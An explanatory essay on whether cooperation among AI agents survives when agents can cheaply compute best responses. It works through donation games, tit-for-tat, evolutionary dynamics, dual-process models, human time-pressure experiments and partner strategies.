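# Whether cooperation among AI agents survives when some agents can compute best responses cheaply

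## Best responses, norms of cooperation and the evolutionary models that test them

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have long used it to study why agents help one another when each could gain by holding back. Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread when successful ones are copied. Both questions now apply to AI agents, which write code, submit documents and help make decisions for people. These agents often meet others working for someone with conflicting interests, as when a buyer's agent meets a seller's. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) describes this situation.

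Suppose two firms each have an AI agent run their computers. Every night, each agent can lend the other firm a kind of machine that the other firm lacks. Lending costs the lender's firm 1 and is worth 4 to the borrower's. One is a norm-following agent, which lends if the other side lent the night before, without checking whether lending pays this time. The other is a calculating agent, which works out each night which choice will earn its own firm the most and lends only if that choice is lending. Whether the lending lasts depends on the result of that calculation.

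### The games

Without the machines, this exchange is the donation game. Each of two players can cooperate, by paying a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b, or defect, by refusing. With b = 4 and c = 1, the values used from here on, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 4. Defecting saves a player 1 whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists call any game with this structure a social dilemma.

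The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In an experiment by David Rand and Gordon Kraft-Todd, reported by the Yale Daily News, four participants each had 40 cents to keep or pay into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied and split evenly among them. Suppose the multiplier is 2. A contribution of 40 cents becomes 80, and each member gets 20, so the contributor loses 20 cents and the other three gain 20 cents each. If all four contribute their 40 cents, each ends with 80.

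In the ultimatum game, two players have conflicting interests in how to divide a sum, say 10. One player proposes a split, which takes effect if the other accepts it. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing.

### Best responses and norms

A best response is the action or strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) defines action a* as a best response to the others' actions if u(a*, others) ≥ u(a′, others) for every alternative a′, where u is the agent's own payoff. When every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a donation game played once, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

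Under a reciprocity norm, whether an agent cooperates depends on how its partner has treated it or others. The standard example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Under a fairness norm, an agent rejects any division of gains that falls short of an accepted standard, even if it ends up with less. For example, a responder in the ultimatum game might turn down anything below 3 out of 10. Refusing an offer of 2 leaves the responder with nothing, so at that moment refusal is not its best response. These limits vary among people. The Centre for Human Progress cites a study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Missouri, in which people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers.

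Norm-following and calculating agents may well act alike on a given occasion. But only calculating agents check their own payoff before acting, so the two behave differently when following the norm would not maximize that payoff.

### When the future makes cooperation pay

In the example of the lending agents, suppose the two firms have a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, of dealing with each other again after each night. The norm-following agent plays tit-for-tat. What should the calculating agent do?

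An agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns b − c in every round, an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). An agent that always defects earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards, because tit-for-tat then defects in every round. Cooperation does at least as well when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. For the values of b and c used here, the threshold is 0.25.

A calculating agent might try something cleverer than permanent defection, such as alternating between defection and cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, it gains b in the first round, loses c in the second when tit-for-tat retaliates, and then repeats this cycle, for a total of (b − δc)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much when δ ≥ c/b, the same condition as for permanent defection.

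| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| 0.90 | 30.00 | 4.00 | 16.32 |

The agreement arises because tit-for-tat's move depends only on the opponent's last move. Cooperating against it lowers an agent's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, if there is one. The net value of cooperating is therefore δb − c, regardless of earlier moves. The best response is to cooperate in every round if this value is positive and to defect in every round if it is negative. The argument assumes that neither side makes mistakes and that neither knows which round will be the last. An agent that knew would defect in that round because its opponent could not retaliate.

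Defecting earns more against a more forgiving partner. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) show in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* that q must stay below 1 − c/(δb), or defectors earn more than the cooperators they exploit. At δ = 0.5 and the values of b and c used above, a reciprocator can forgive just under half of all defections.

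### Selection without calculation

Evolutionary models don't assume that agents work out best responses. Each agent carries a strategy, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection on populations of 20 language-model agents that solved arithmetic problems. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions, and no agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When only the length of the output cost money, agents came to write about half as much and accuracy fell to 10%, because in this model shorter answers were more often wrong. Norms of cooperation could change in the same way if they are correlated with a trait that the market rewards.

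The simplest question about such a population is whether it can resist a new strategy. Suppose everyone plays strategy S and a few agents switch to M. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) sets out the usual tests. S must be a best response to itself, meaning that M earns no more against S than S does. If M earns exactly as much, the result depends on the rare encounters with M. S is neutrally stable if, in every such tie, it earns at least as much against M as M earns against itself, and evolutionarily stable if it always earns strictly more.

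With δ above 0.25 and no mistakes, no rival earns more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat earns against itself. But an agent that always cooperates earns exactly as much in every pairing of the two strategies, because neither defects first. Tit-for-tat is therefore only neutrally stable. Unconditional cooperators can accumulate by chance, and once there are enough of them, a defector can profit by exploiting them. In the simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, populations went through this cycle repeatedly: strategies close to tit-for-tat displaced defectors, generosity drifted upward, and defectors came back. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a proof that the repeated prisoner's dilemma, of which the donation game is a special case, has no evolutionarily stable strategy unless complex strategies are penalized. For a company running thousands of identical agents, a stability test can show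 whether one deviant variant would gain ground, but not how soon such a variant will appear or what happens if several appear together.

Replicator dynamics, the standard equation of the field, track the whole mix of strategies instead of a single invader. A strategy's share x of the population grows at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average across the population. For example, in a population of tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors with δ = 0.5, two tit-for-tat players earn 6 each from their encounters and two defectors earn nothing. When the two types meet, the tit-for-tat player loses 1 and the defector earns 4. If tit-for-tat players make up a share x, they average 7x − 1 and defectors average 4x, which are equal at x = 1/3. Tit-for-tat takes over if it starts above that share, and defection takes over if tit-for-tat starts below it.

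*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies this method to language models. Three types of agent play one another, and the equation is run on a table of their average payoffs. The procedure takes little computation and is easy to interpret, but the payoffs stay fixed while the types' shares of the population change, and a type absent at the start cannot appear later. It suits a market in which customers move between existing products better than one in which developers keep releasing new ones.

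The equation also assumes an infinite population, in which chance averages out. The Moran process instead models a population of fixed size N. Each step picks one agent to copy, with better odds for higher earners, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. In the long run one strategy takes over entirely, and a single newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage does so with probability 1/N. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses populations of twelve, where chance matters a good deal. When eleven defectors and one tit-for-tat player all meet each other at δ = 0.9, the tit-for-tat player averages −1 and the defectors 0.36, since a single reciprocator has no one to cooperate with. If chance replaces one defector with a copy of the reciprocator, the two reciprocators average 1.82 and the defectors 0.73, so tit-for-tat gains the advantage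 only after that first copy.

Population size and the supply of new strategies can determine whether agents cooperate, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated agents that compare their earnings with those of a randomly chosen role model and tend to copy higher earners. In donation games where the cost was close to the benefit, a population of 1,000 under strong selection cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5% and 5% of updates introduced a random strategy. When fewer than 0.01% did, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating. More frequent random strategies slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation in large populations, but shortened the cooperative spells in populations of 100. Evolutionary results from a few dozen agents are therefore weak evidence about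 how a few thousand would behave.

Whether cooperation is stable also depends on which payoffs agents use to decide whom to copy. Glynatsi and colleagues compared agents that use average payoffs with agents that use only the last round's payoff. Under strong selection, using only the last round changes the condition for stable cooperation from δ > c/b to δ > 1/2, whatever the benefit and cost. At δ = 0.4, the lending agents would meet the first condition but not the second. A defector among tit-for-tat players has a 60% chance that its last round was also its first, and in that case its payoff is 4 against the cooperators' 3. An operator who replaces agents based on their latest result could therefore eliminate a norm that earns more over the whole relationship.

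### Copied, replaced or retrained

All these models describe agents that others copy or remove, but developers also retrain AI systems. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) places selection at the level of the whole trained model, which developers keep, modify, distil into a successor or abandon. Training within a single run is closer to an organism's development. A retrained agent can move straight to a strategy that no other agent has tried.

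The difference is clearest in speed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection among fixed behaviours with inherited learning and with self-directed search, in which agents generate and test variants of themselves. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. Learning removes that delay, and self-directed search is faster still when it works well enough. Success in their model depends on a changing environment and never on a partner's strategy, so the result concerns how fast agents approach a best response and does not establish whether that response is cooperative. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who imitate one another's choice of AI assistant. It shows where the pressures lead in the model, but makes no claim about how quickly any real population would get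 there.

### What "cheap" can mean

People who say that agents can compute best responses easily may be referring to any of three difficulties, and better hardware does not reduce them equally.

An agent may have to learn which game it is in, because the best response to a long-standing partner differs from the best response to a firm that will never call again. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) presents an evolutionary model in which agents can give up some of their payoff to find out which game they are in.

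Once the agent knows the game and its partner's strategy, it still has to compute the best response. For simple partners, this already takes very little computation. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, consider partners who look back one round and always have some chance of making either move. Against any such partner, one of the 16 strategies that react to the last round without randomising is a best response, so a program can try them all; most of their calculations took seconds. This doesn't extend to every partner. Dargaj and Simonsen describe programs for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma to which best responses exist, but no computer can play one because that would require answering questions that no algorithm can answer. Those programs were deliberately built to have this property, and nothing suggests that ordinary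 norms resemble them; tit-for-tat certainly does not.

Computing power may not help an agent predict an unknown partner. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Neither knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. If one player forecasts tails and acts on it, an opponent who forecasts well anticipates this and changes its own move, which makes the first player's forecast wrong. Foster and Young prove that in some games of this kind rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. Players of matching pennies have almost nothing to gain from cooperation, so the proof does not apply to the donation game, where a partner may benefit from being predictable.

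The calculating agent still cannot tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation until it defects once. At δ = 0.9, a single defection against tit-for-tat saves 1 but loses an expected 3.6 in the next round, for a net loss of 2.6. Against a partner that never forgives, the same defection has a net loss of 26, and a faster processor would not reduce either loss.

One view is that cooperation erodes when agents can easily calculate best responses, because they will defect whenever they can tell that they won't meet a partner again. A second view is that calculating agents will choose to cooperate if enough partners reciprocate and are likely to meet them again. The third is that selection preserves agents committed to fairness, because a partner who expects them to refuse an unfair offer has reason to make a better one.

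## The view that cheap calculation erodes cooperation

The argument that easy calculation erodes cooperation starts with encounters that no later round will follow, where defection is the best response. An agent that cooperates in such an encounter is following a norm or doesn't know that no later round is coming. If agents can find this out with little computation, fewer will cooperate out of ignorance. Under some conditions, defection spreads backwards from the last encounter to all the earlier ones.

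### Games of known length

Suppose the two firms sign a contract for exactly ten nights of lending, and both their agents calculate best responses. On night 10, neither agent can punish a refusal later, so each saves 1 by refusing to lend. On night 9, each agent knows that the other will refuse on night 10 whatever happens now. Lending on night 9 therefore can't secure lending on night 10, so both refuse. The same reasoning applies to night 8, and so on back to night 1. The firms earn nothing, although lending every night would have earned each 30. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

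The conclusion holds only if each agent can calculate, expects the other to calculate, expects the other to expect this, and so on. Tit-for-tat does not look ahead, so the best response to it is to lend for nine nights and refuse on the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 4 = 31 instead of 30. If every agent adopts that plan, each earns 27, and the best response is to stop one night sooner, for 8 × 3 + 4 = 28. Each further step of reasoning gains an agent 1 and removes another night of lending. Agents that reason only one or two steps ahead still lend on most nights, while agents that reason ten steps ahead never lend.

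People don't usually follow backward induction all the way to constant defection. *A Continuous Dilemma* reports an experiment on prisoner's dilemmas played in continuous time, with payoffs accumulating over 60 seconds. In most cases, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. Sessions with only eight subperiods produced less than half as much cooperation, and one-shot sessions produced almost none. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the experimenters shortened the subperiods, probably because a defector has little time to profit when the other player can retaliate within a second. Very short rounds also shrink the gain from each step of backward induction, so even the small effort of counting rounds could outweigh it.

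Backward induction also needs a last round that both sides can identify. In *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games*, cooperation could become established if the interaction repeats and the number of rounds is partly random. Many business relationships meet both conditions. But an agent that deals with many firms has to work out which ones will come back.

### Paying to find out which game it is

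*Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends Bear and Rand's 2016 model of that problem. A share p of encounters have a future, and the remaining 1 − p are one-shot donation games. In an encounter with a future, two cooperators earn b − c each, and any other pair of choices earns both players zero. The zeros are a simplification. A cooperator who meets a defector soon stops cooperating, so over a long relationship neither gains or loses much. In these encounters, a player's best response is thus to match the other player's choice.

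An agent does not know at the outset which of the two kinds of encounter it is in. It can act on intuition, making the same default move in both, or it can deliberate, accepting a deduction from its payoff to find out which kind it is in before choosing a move. The deduction varies between encounters and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and d. Each agent deliberates only when the deduction is no more than its threshold T, so it deliberates in a share T/d of its encounters. Selection acts on the default move, the moves that follow deliberation and the threshold.

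An agent that cooperates by default among others like itself gains from deliberating only when an encounter is one-shot. It then defects and saves c, whatever its partner does. In a repeated encounter, it cooperates, as it would have done without deliberating. Since a share 1 − p of encounters are one-shot, deliberation saves the agent c(1 − p) on average. It should deliberate only if the effort reduces its payoff by less than this amount, so the threshold is T = c(1 − p).

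When deliberating would reduce its payoff by more than T, the agent acts without knowing whether the encounter has a future. Cooperating gains b − c in encounters with a future and loses c in the others, so it beats defecting when p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b. The same ratio was the minimum continuation probability for cooperating with tit-for-tat. Bear and colleagues use the term dual-process cooperator for an agent that follows a norm above the threshold T and calculates below it. Intuitive defectors, which always defect and never deliberate, are also an equilibrium at every value of p. With b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1, selection favours dual-process cooperators once p reaches about 0.3.

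Now let p = 0.6, so T = 0.4. The table shows what happens to a population of dual-process cooperators as deliberation requires a smaller deduction from their payoffs. The last column is the average payoff per encounter after this deduction.

| Highest deliberation cost, d | Share of encounters with deliberation | Cooperation in one-shot encounters | Overall cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
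| 2 | 20% | 80% | 92% | 2.72 |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 84% | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 68% | 1.88 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 1.75 |

As d falls from 1 to 0.4, cooperation drops from 60% to zero in one-shot encounters and from 84% to 60% overall, but stays at 100% in repeated encounters. With deliberation this easy, the lending agent would keep lending to its regular partner but stop lending to firms it will never deal with again.

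The agents also earn less. Deliberating lets an agent save 1 by defecting in a one-shot encounter, but its partner then misses out on a benefit of 4. Once d is below 0.4, agents no longer cooperate in one-shot encounters, and payoffs recover slightly as d falls further. They rise to at most 1.80, compared with the 3 that each agent would earn if none could deliberate.

Cooperation may be slow to return if deliberation becomes computationally demanding again. At d = 0.4 and below, agents never use their default, so selection no longer keeps it cooperative. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) reports a similar effect in simulations of the same model, where responses that agents hardly ever used drifted towards even odds of cooperating and defecting. If deliberation became demanding again, some agents would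 fall back on a default of defection.

Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that the model's main result is built into its assumptions. In the model, an altruist who knows that an encounter is one-shot and cooperates anyway earns less than an agent who defects, so altruists die out. Yet many people reward cooperation and punish norm violations at their own expense. This is a serious objection to the model as an account of human cooperation, but it has less force against the argument about calculating agents, which by definition maximize their own payoff. That argument does not, however, cover agents whose developers built them to value their partner's payoff as well.

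### Deliberation that makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that deliberation always gives the right answer. Bear and colleagues also let it be right only with probability y. Errors lower its value in two ways. The agent saves c in a one-shot encounter only when it recognises the encounter as one-shot, and it sometimes defects against a partner it will meet again, which forfeits b − c if that partner cooperates. The value of deliberating becomes

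c(1 − p)y − p(b − c)(1 − y)[1 − (T/d)(1 − y)],

where the square bracket is the chance that the partner has not made the same mistake.

When p = 0.6 and d = 1, reducing the accuracy of deliberation from 100% to 90% lowers the threshold T from 0.4 to about 0.18 and raises overall cooperation from 84% to 92%. The benefit b now matters too, because a mistaken defection forfeits more when cooperation is worth more. If b were 8 instead of 4, deliberating would lower an agent's average payoff even if it took no effort, so the agent would cooperate with everyone.

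Easy calculation therefore erodes cooperation only if it is also accurate, and accuracy is harder to achieve than speed. Whether a customer will come back may depend on events that no amount of computing can reveal. But some developers will have good data on this, such as the order histories of thousands of similar customers, and their agents will come close to perfect accuracy.

### Intuition that reads cues

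In Bear and colleagues' other extension, agents have some information about an encounter before they deliberate. Cues such as a partner's accent or dress might suggest whether the two will meet again, and an agent can base its default response on them. If the cues are right three times in four, an agent that follows them without deliberating cooperates in 75% of repeated encounters and 25% of one-shot encounters. Deliberation corrects both kinds of error, raising the first figure to 100% and lowering the second to 0%. For such an agent, deliberation that takes little effort increases cooperation in repeated encounters while still removing it from one-shot encounters. As a human example, Bear and colleagues suggest that someone who instinctively distrusts members of another ethnic group may cooperate with them after thinking about whether they would reciprocate.

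When repeated encounters are common enough, selection favours agents that ignore even fairly reliable cues and cooperate by default, because wrongly defecting against a regular partner forfeits a payoff of 3, while wrongly cooperating with a stranger loses only 1. Bear and colleagues found no stable strategy in which deliberation increases cooperation in one-shot dilemmas.

### Who meets whom

In these models, any agent can meet any other. Mosleh and Rand instead placed 100 agents on networks where each interacts only with its neighbours and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more. When agents had fewer neighbours, cooperation by default could spread with a smaller share of repeated encounters, and agents would give up less of their payoff to deliberate. With fewer than b/c neighbours (here, fewer than four), selection favoured cooperation even when every encounter was one-shot. Copying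 among neighbours produces clusters of agents with the same strategy. An agent that starts defecting in one-shot encounters soon has neighbours that do the same, so it gains little from working out when defection would go unpunished.

That protection depends on how agents change their behaviour. Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, kept the networks but replaced copying with learning, so that each agent became more likely to repeat choices that had recently brought it higher payoffs. Agents still switched from intuitive defection to dual-process cooperation, but having fewer neighbours now made cooperation harder to establish. With two neighbours each, agents came to cooperate by default only when more than half of encounters had future consequences. The most payoff they would give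 up to deliberate was also about twice as high as in Mosleh and Rand's simulations for nearly every value of p. Mastrandrea and colleagues leave open why the effect of having fewer neighbours reversed. A sparse network is therefore not an obvious safeguard for cooperation among software agents that learn from their own rewards.

### When deliberation adds cooperation

All the results so far also assume that every deliberation cost between 0 and d is equally likely. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) shows that under other distributions, selection can favour dual-process defectors, which defect by default and use deliberation to cooperate when an encounter has future consequences.

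The case p = 0.2 and d = 1 shows why equally likely costs rule this out. An agent that defects by default gains from deliberating only if the encounter has a future and its partner has deliberated too. Deliberation is therefore worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times the partner's chance of deliberating. If partners deliberate at costs up to 0.5, they deliberate half the time, and the agent should deliberate only at costs up to 0.3. Partners facing that agent should then deliberate only at costs up to 0.18, and the limit keeps falling toward zero until everyone is an intuitive defector.

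Suppose instead that deliberation costs 0.2 in nine encounters out of ten and 1 in the tenth. If partners deliberate whenever it costs 0.2, deliberation is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. That is more than 0.2 and less than 1, so every agent has reason to do the same. They then cooperate in 90% of encounters with a future, whereas intuitive defectors would never cooperate in them. Jagau and van Veelen (2016) wrote in an earlier seminar abstract that this can happen when costs follow a hump-shaped distribution, such as the normal distribution, in which middling costs are the most common.

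The same abstract describes two other ways the original model is too narrow. Agents may not need to deliberate if they can wait and see whether a second round arrives. And if partners can observe whether an agent deliberates, the agent may choose not to.

Jagau and van Veelen's result supports the view that easy calculation erodes cooperation, but only for agents that cooperate by default. Deliberation can only reduce their cooperation, whereas it can only increase cooperation among agents that defect by default. Suppose the effort of deliberating never takes more than 0.1 off an agent's payoff. An agent then does best by always deliberating when all the others do, whether the share of encounters with a future, p, is 0.6 or 0.2. Agents that always deliberate cooperate only in encounters with a future. Cooperation would therefore fall from 100% to 60% among habitual cooperators at p = 0.6,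 and rise from zero to 20% among habitual defectors at p = 0.2, although several defectors would have to start deliberating together because a lone one gains nothing. When deliberation takes very little effort, cooperation moves towards the share of encounters in which it benefits the agent, whether it starts above or below that share.

### Experiments on people

If people resemble dual-process cooperators, making them decide quickly should raise cooperation in one-shot dilemmas and leave it unchanged where cooperating is in their own interest. An influential 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak seemed to confirm the first prediction. In a one-shot public goods game, participants who decided within 10 seconds contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited at least 10 seconds.

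In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) then pooled 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, that used various methods to make people rely more on intuition or more on deliberation. Intuition raised cooperation by 17.3% in the 51 studies where defection always earned more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's account of the paper. It made no significant difference in the 16 studies where cooperation could earn more, and both results fit the model.

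A large replication of the 2012 experiment did not find that time pressure increased contributions. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 21 laboratories and 3,596 participants, each of whom divided about $4 between themselves and a common pool that the experimenters doubled. Participants under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). In the original data, with everyone included, participants under time pressure contributed 8.6 points more.

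The gap between 15 points and 8.6 comes from the people who missed the deadline, whom the 2012 analysis left out. When Bouwmeester and colleagues also left them out, they found a large difference, of 10.37 points. But 65.9% of their participants under time pressure had answered too late, while only 7.5% of the others had answered too early. People who decide quickly tend to give more anyway, so dropping the slow ones from one group raises that group's average contribution even if time pressure has no effect on giving.

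Mosleh and Rand reply that a deadline that two thirds of participants miss is a poor test of intuition, and they cite a later preregistered study that fixed this non-compliance and found more cooperation under time pressure. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) also tried to fix non-compliance and reports evidence for intuitive cooperation. According to the paper, this is the first such evidence from researchers outside the original group using time pressure in a social dilemma, and none of 12 earlier independent studies had found a positive effect. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), however, extreme time pressure reduced cooperation. The experimenters started the clock on the instruction screen so that participants could not think the problem through before the countdown began.

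Rand's later analysis of 91 experiments, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, found that manipulating emotion had a larger effect than the other methods. When the emotion experiments were excluded, intuition raised cooperation by 1.6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant effect (p = .009). An average effect this small gives the erosion view little support. It does not refute the model either, because time limits, distracting tasks and the other methods change how much people deliberate without making deliberation nearly effortless. Human habits also reveal little about software, whose defaults come from its developers. Some reasoning models, language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, do free-ride in social dilemmas.

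The effect may be limited to people with cooperative habits and no experience of such games. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) reports a public goods experiment in which 963 participants could each contribute up to 40 cents. In the version with a multiplier of 6, each cent contributed returned 1.5 cents to the contributor, and time pressure made no difference, as the model predicts. In the version with a multiplier of 2, contributing lost money, and time pressure made no difference on average. It raised contributions, by about 12 cents, only among participants who had never played such games and trusted the people around them more than most participants did. Only 15% of participants were new to the games, so this estimate rests on few people.

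Bear and Rand's *When Deliberation Isn't Smart* describes another experiment, in which Rand and Alex Peysakhovich changed participants' habits. Some participants first played with partners they were likely to meet again, and others with partners who changed frequently and knew nothing of their past behaviour. All of them could then pay to help anonymous strangers. Those used to lasting partnerships helped much more. The difference was largest among people who tended to rely on intuition, while the more deliberative participants behaved much the same whichever partners they had started with.

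## The view that calculating agents cooperate when partners reciprocate

Defection is the best response to some partners but not to others. Suppose the two lending agents deal with each other for so many nights that the first and last few hardly affect the average. The table shows a calculating agent's best response to each of five rules its partner might follow, with b = 4 and c = 1 as before.

| Partner's rule | Best response | Calculating agent's payoff per night | Partner's payoff per night |
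|---|---|---|---|
| Always lend | Never lend | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| Return every loan, forgive 90% of refusals | Never lend | 3.60 | −0.90 |
| Return every loan, forgive 50% of refusals | Always lend | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always lend | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Never lend | Never lend | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The calculating agent always maximizes its own payoff, but it profits from refusing to lend only if its partner keeps lending to agents that refuse. On this view, cooperation is at risk where too few partners retaliate, however fast the other agents can calculate. Faster calculation may even help, because an agent that knows its partner plays tit-for-tat and can compute the best response lends from the first night, while a less capable agent may refuse several times before it learns that refusing doesn't raise its payoff.

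### What repetition allows

The general result behind the table is the folk theorem. It covers every pair of average payoffs that two players could produce by some pattern of cooperating and defecting, and that gives each of them more than mutual defection would. Some Nash equilibrium produces each such pair if the continuation probability δ is high enough. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, describe the usual proof, in which both players follow an agreed pattern and any departure from it leads to defection in every later round.

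The pattern of cooperation can be unequal. Suppose one agent lends every night and the other only every second night, averaging 1 and 3.5 a night respectively. On a night when both are due to lend, the worse-off agent could refuse and earn 4 that night but nothing afterwards. Once δ reaches about 0.64, it does better by keeping to the pattern. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at any value of δ. The folk theorem therefore shows that calculating agents can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or that they will share the gains equally.

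### Partner strategies

An agent that uses a partner strategy can rule out most of these outcomes by itself. Hilbe and colleagues define a partner strategy as one whose user never defects first and which ensures that, if the user's average payoff falls below the payoff for mutual cooperation (here 3), the other player also earns less than 3. Both properties hold regardless of the other player's goals or how much of the past it remembers. A calculating agent that meets a partner strategy therefore cannot earn more than 3, and it can earn 3 only if its partner earns at least 3.

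Generous tit-for-tat, which always returns a loan and forgives a refusal with probability q, is a partner strategy if q is low enough. Suppose the other agent lends on a share s of nights. Generous tit-for-tat then lends on a share s + q(1 − s), so the other agent's average payoff is

b[s + q(1 − s)] − cs = bq + s[b(1 − q) − c].

Lending more often raises this payoff only if b(1 − q) > c, or q < 1 − c/b, which is 0.75 for the lending agents. An agent that always lends averages 3 at any q, while one that never lends averages 2 at q = 0.5 and 3.6 at q = 0.9. At q = 0.75, the agent averages 3 however often it lends. Glynatsi and colleagues found that shorter relationships allow less forgiveness.

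Forgiveness matters because agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally refuses to lend once, they then take turns refusing, and each averages 1.5 per round instead of 3. If both players instead forgive a refusal with probability q = 0.5, a mistaken refusal leads on average to one retaliation before lending resumes.

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the condition that determines whether a strategy that depends only on the last round is a partner strategy, assuming that the game goes on indefinitely. An agent that switches from lending to refusing has to switch back before it can do so again, so over a long game the two kinds of switch are equally frequent. The proof uses this to limit how often each combination of moves can occur, whatever the other player does. Many norms meet Akin's condition when b = 4 and c = 1. A strategy that starts by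 lending and keeps lending after nights when both agents lent is a partner strategy if, after lending to an agent that refused, it lends again with probability below two-thirds. This holds whatever it does after other nights.

The harshest of these strategies lends until the first refusal and then never lends again. Hilbe and colleagues prove that if it is not a partner strategy at some value of δ, no other strategy that remembers only one round is one at that value. It fails when δ, the chance of another night, is at or below c/b, which is 25% here, so no such norm then gives a calculating agent a reason to cooperate. Some norms need longer relationships. For example, win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, is a partner strategy only if δ is above 1/3.

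Best responses stay easy to find when reciprocators remember more than one round. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, if a partner reacts only to the other player's last n moves, that player has at least one best response that involves no randomising and depends only on their own last n moves. That leaves 16 candidate strategies to check when n is 2 and 256 when n is 3.

### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

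If a contract lasts exactly ten nights and each calculating agent is certain how the other reasons, backward induction leads both to refuse to cooperate from the start. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt can restore cooperation. In its main model, one player assigns probability ε to the other being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, the other is a calculating agent that knows about this doubt.

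On night 9, the unsure agent must decide whether to lend to a partner who lent the night before. It loses 1 by lending. A tit-for-tat partner will return the loan on night 10, which is worth 4 to the agent, but a calculating partner will refuse on the last night whatever happens. The expected return is 4ε, so lending is worthwhile if ε is greater than c/b, or 0.25.

Earlier in a long contract, a much smaller chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is enough to make lending worthwhile. Lending to a tit-for-tat partner then keeps a whole series of exchanges going instead of securing a single loan. A calculating partner also has reason to return loans, because refusing would reveal that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, and two agents that each know the other is calculating refuse for the rest of the contract.

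Suppose 100 nights remain and ε is only 0.05. The unsure agent could lend until its partner first refuses, then never lend again. This would earn 300 against tit-for-tat and lose at most 1 against a calculating partner, for an expected total of at least 14. A calculating partner that refuses now gets at most 4, because it will earn nothing afterwards. The bounds in the proof by Kreps and colleagues imply that it gets at least 6.7 by returning loans as tit-for-tat would, so it returns them, and the unsure agent cannot tell which kind of partner it has.

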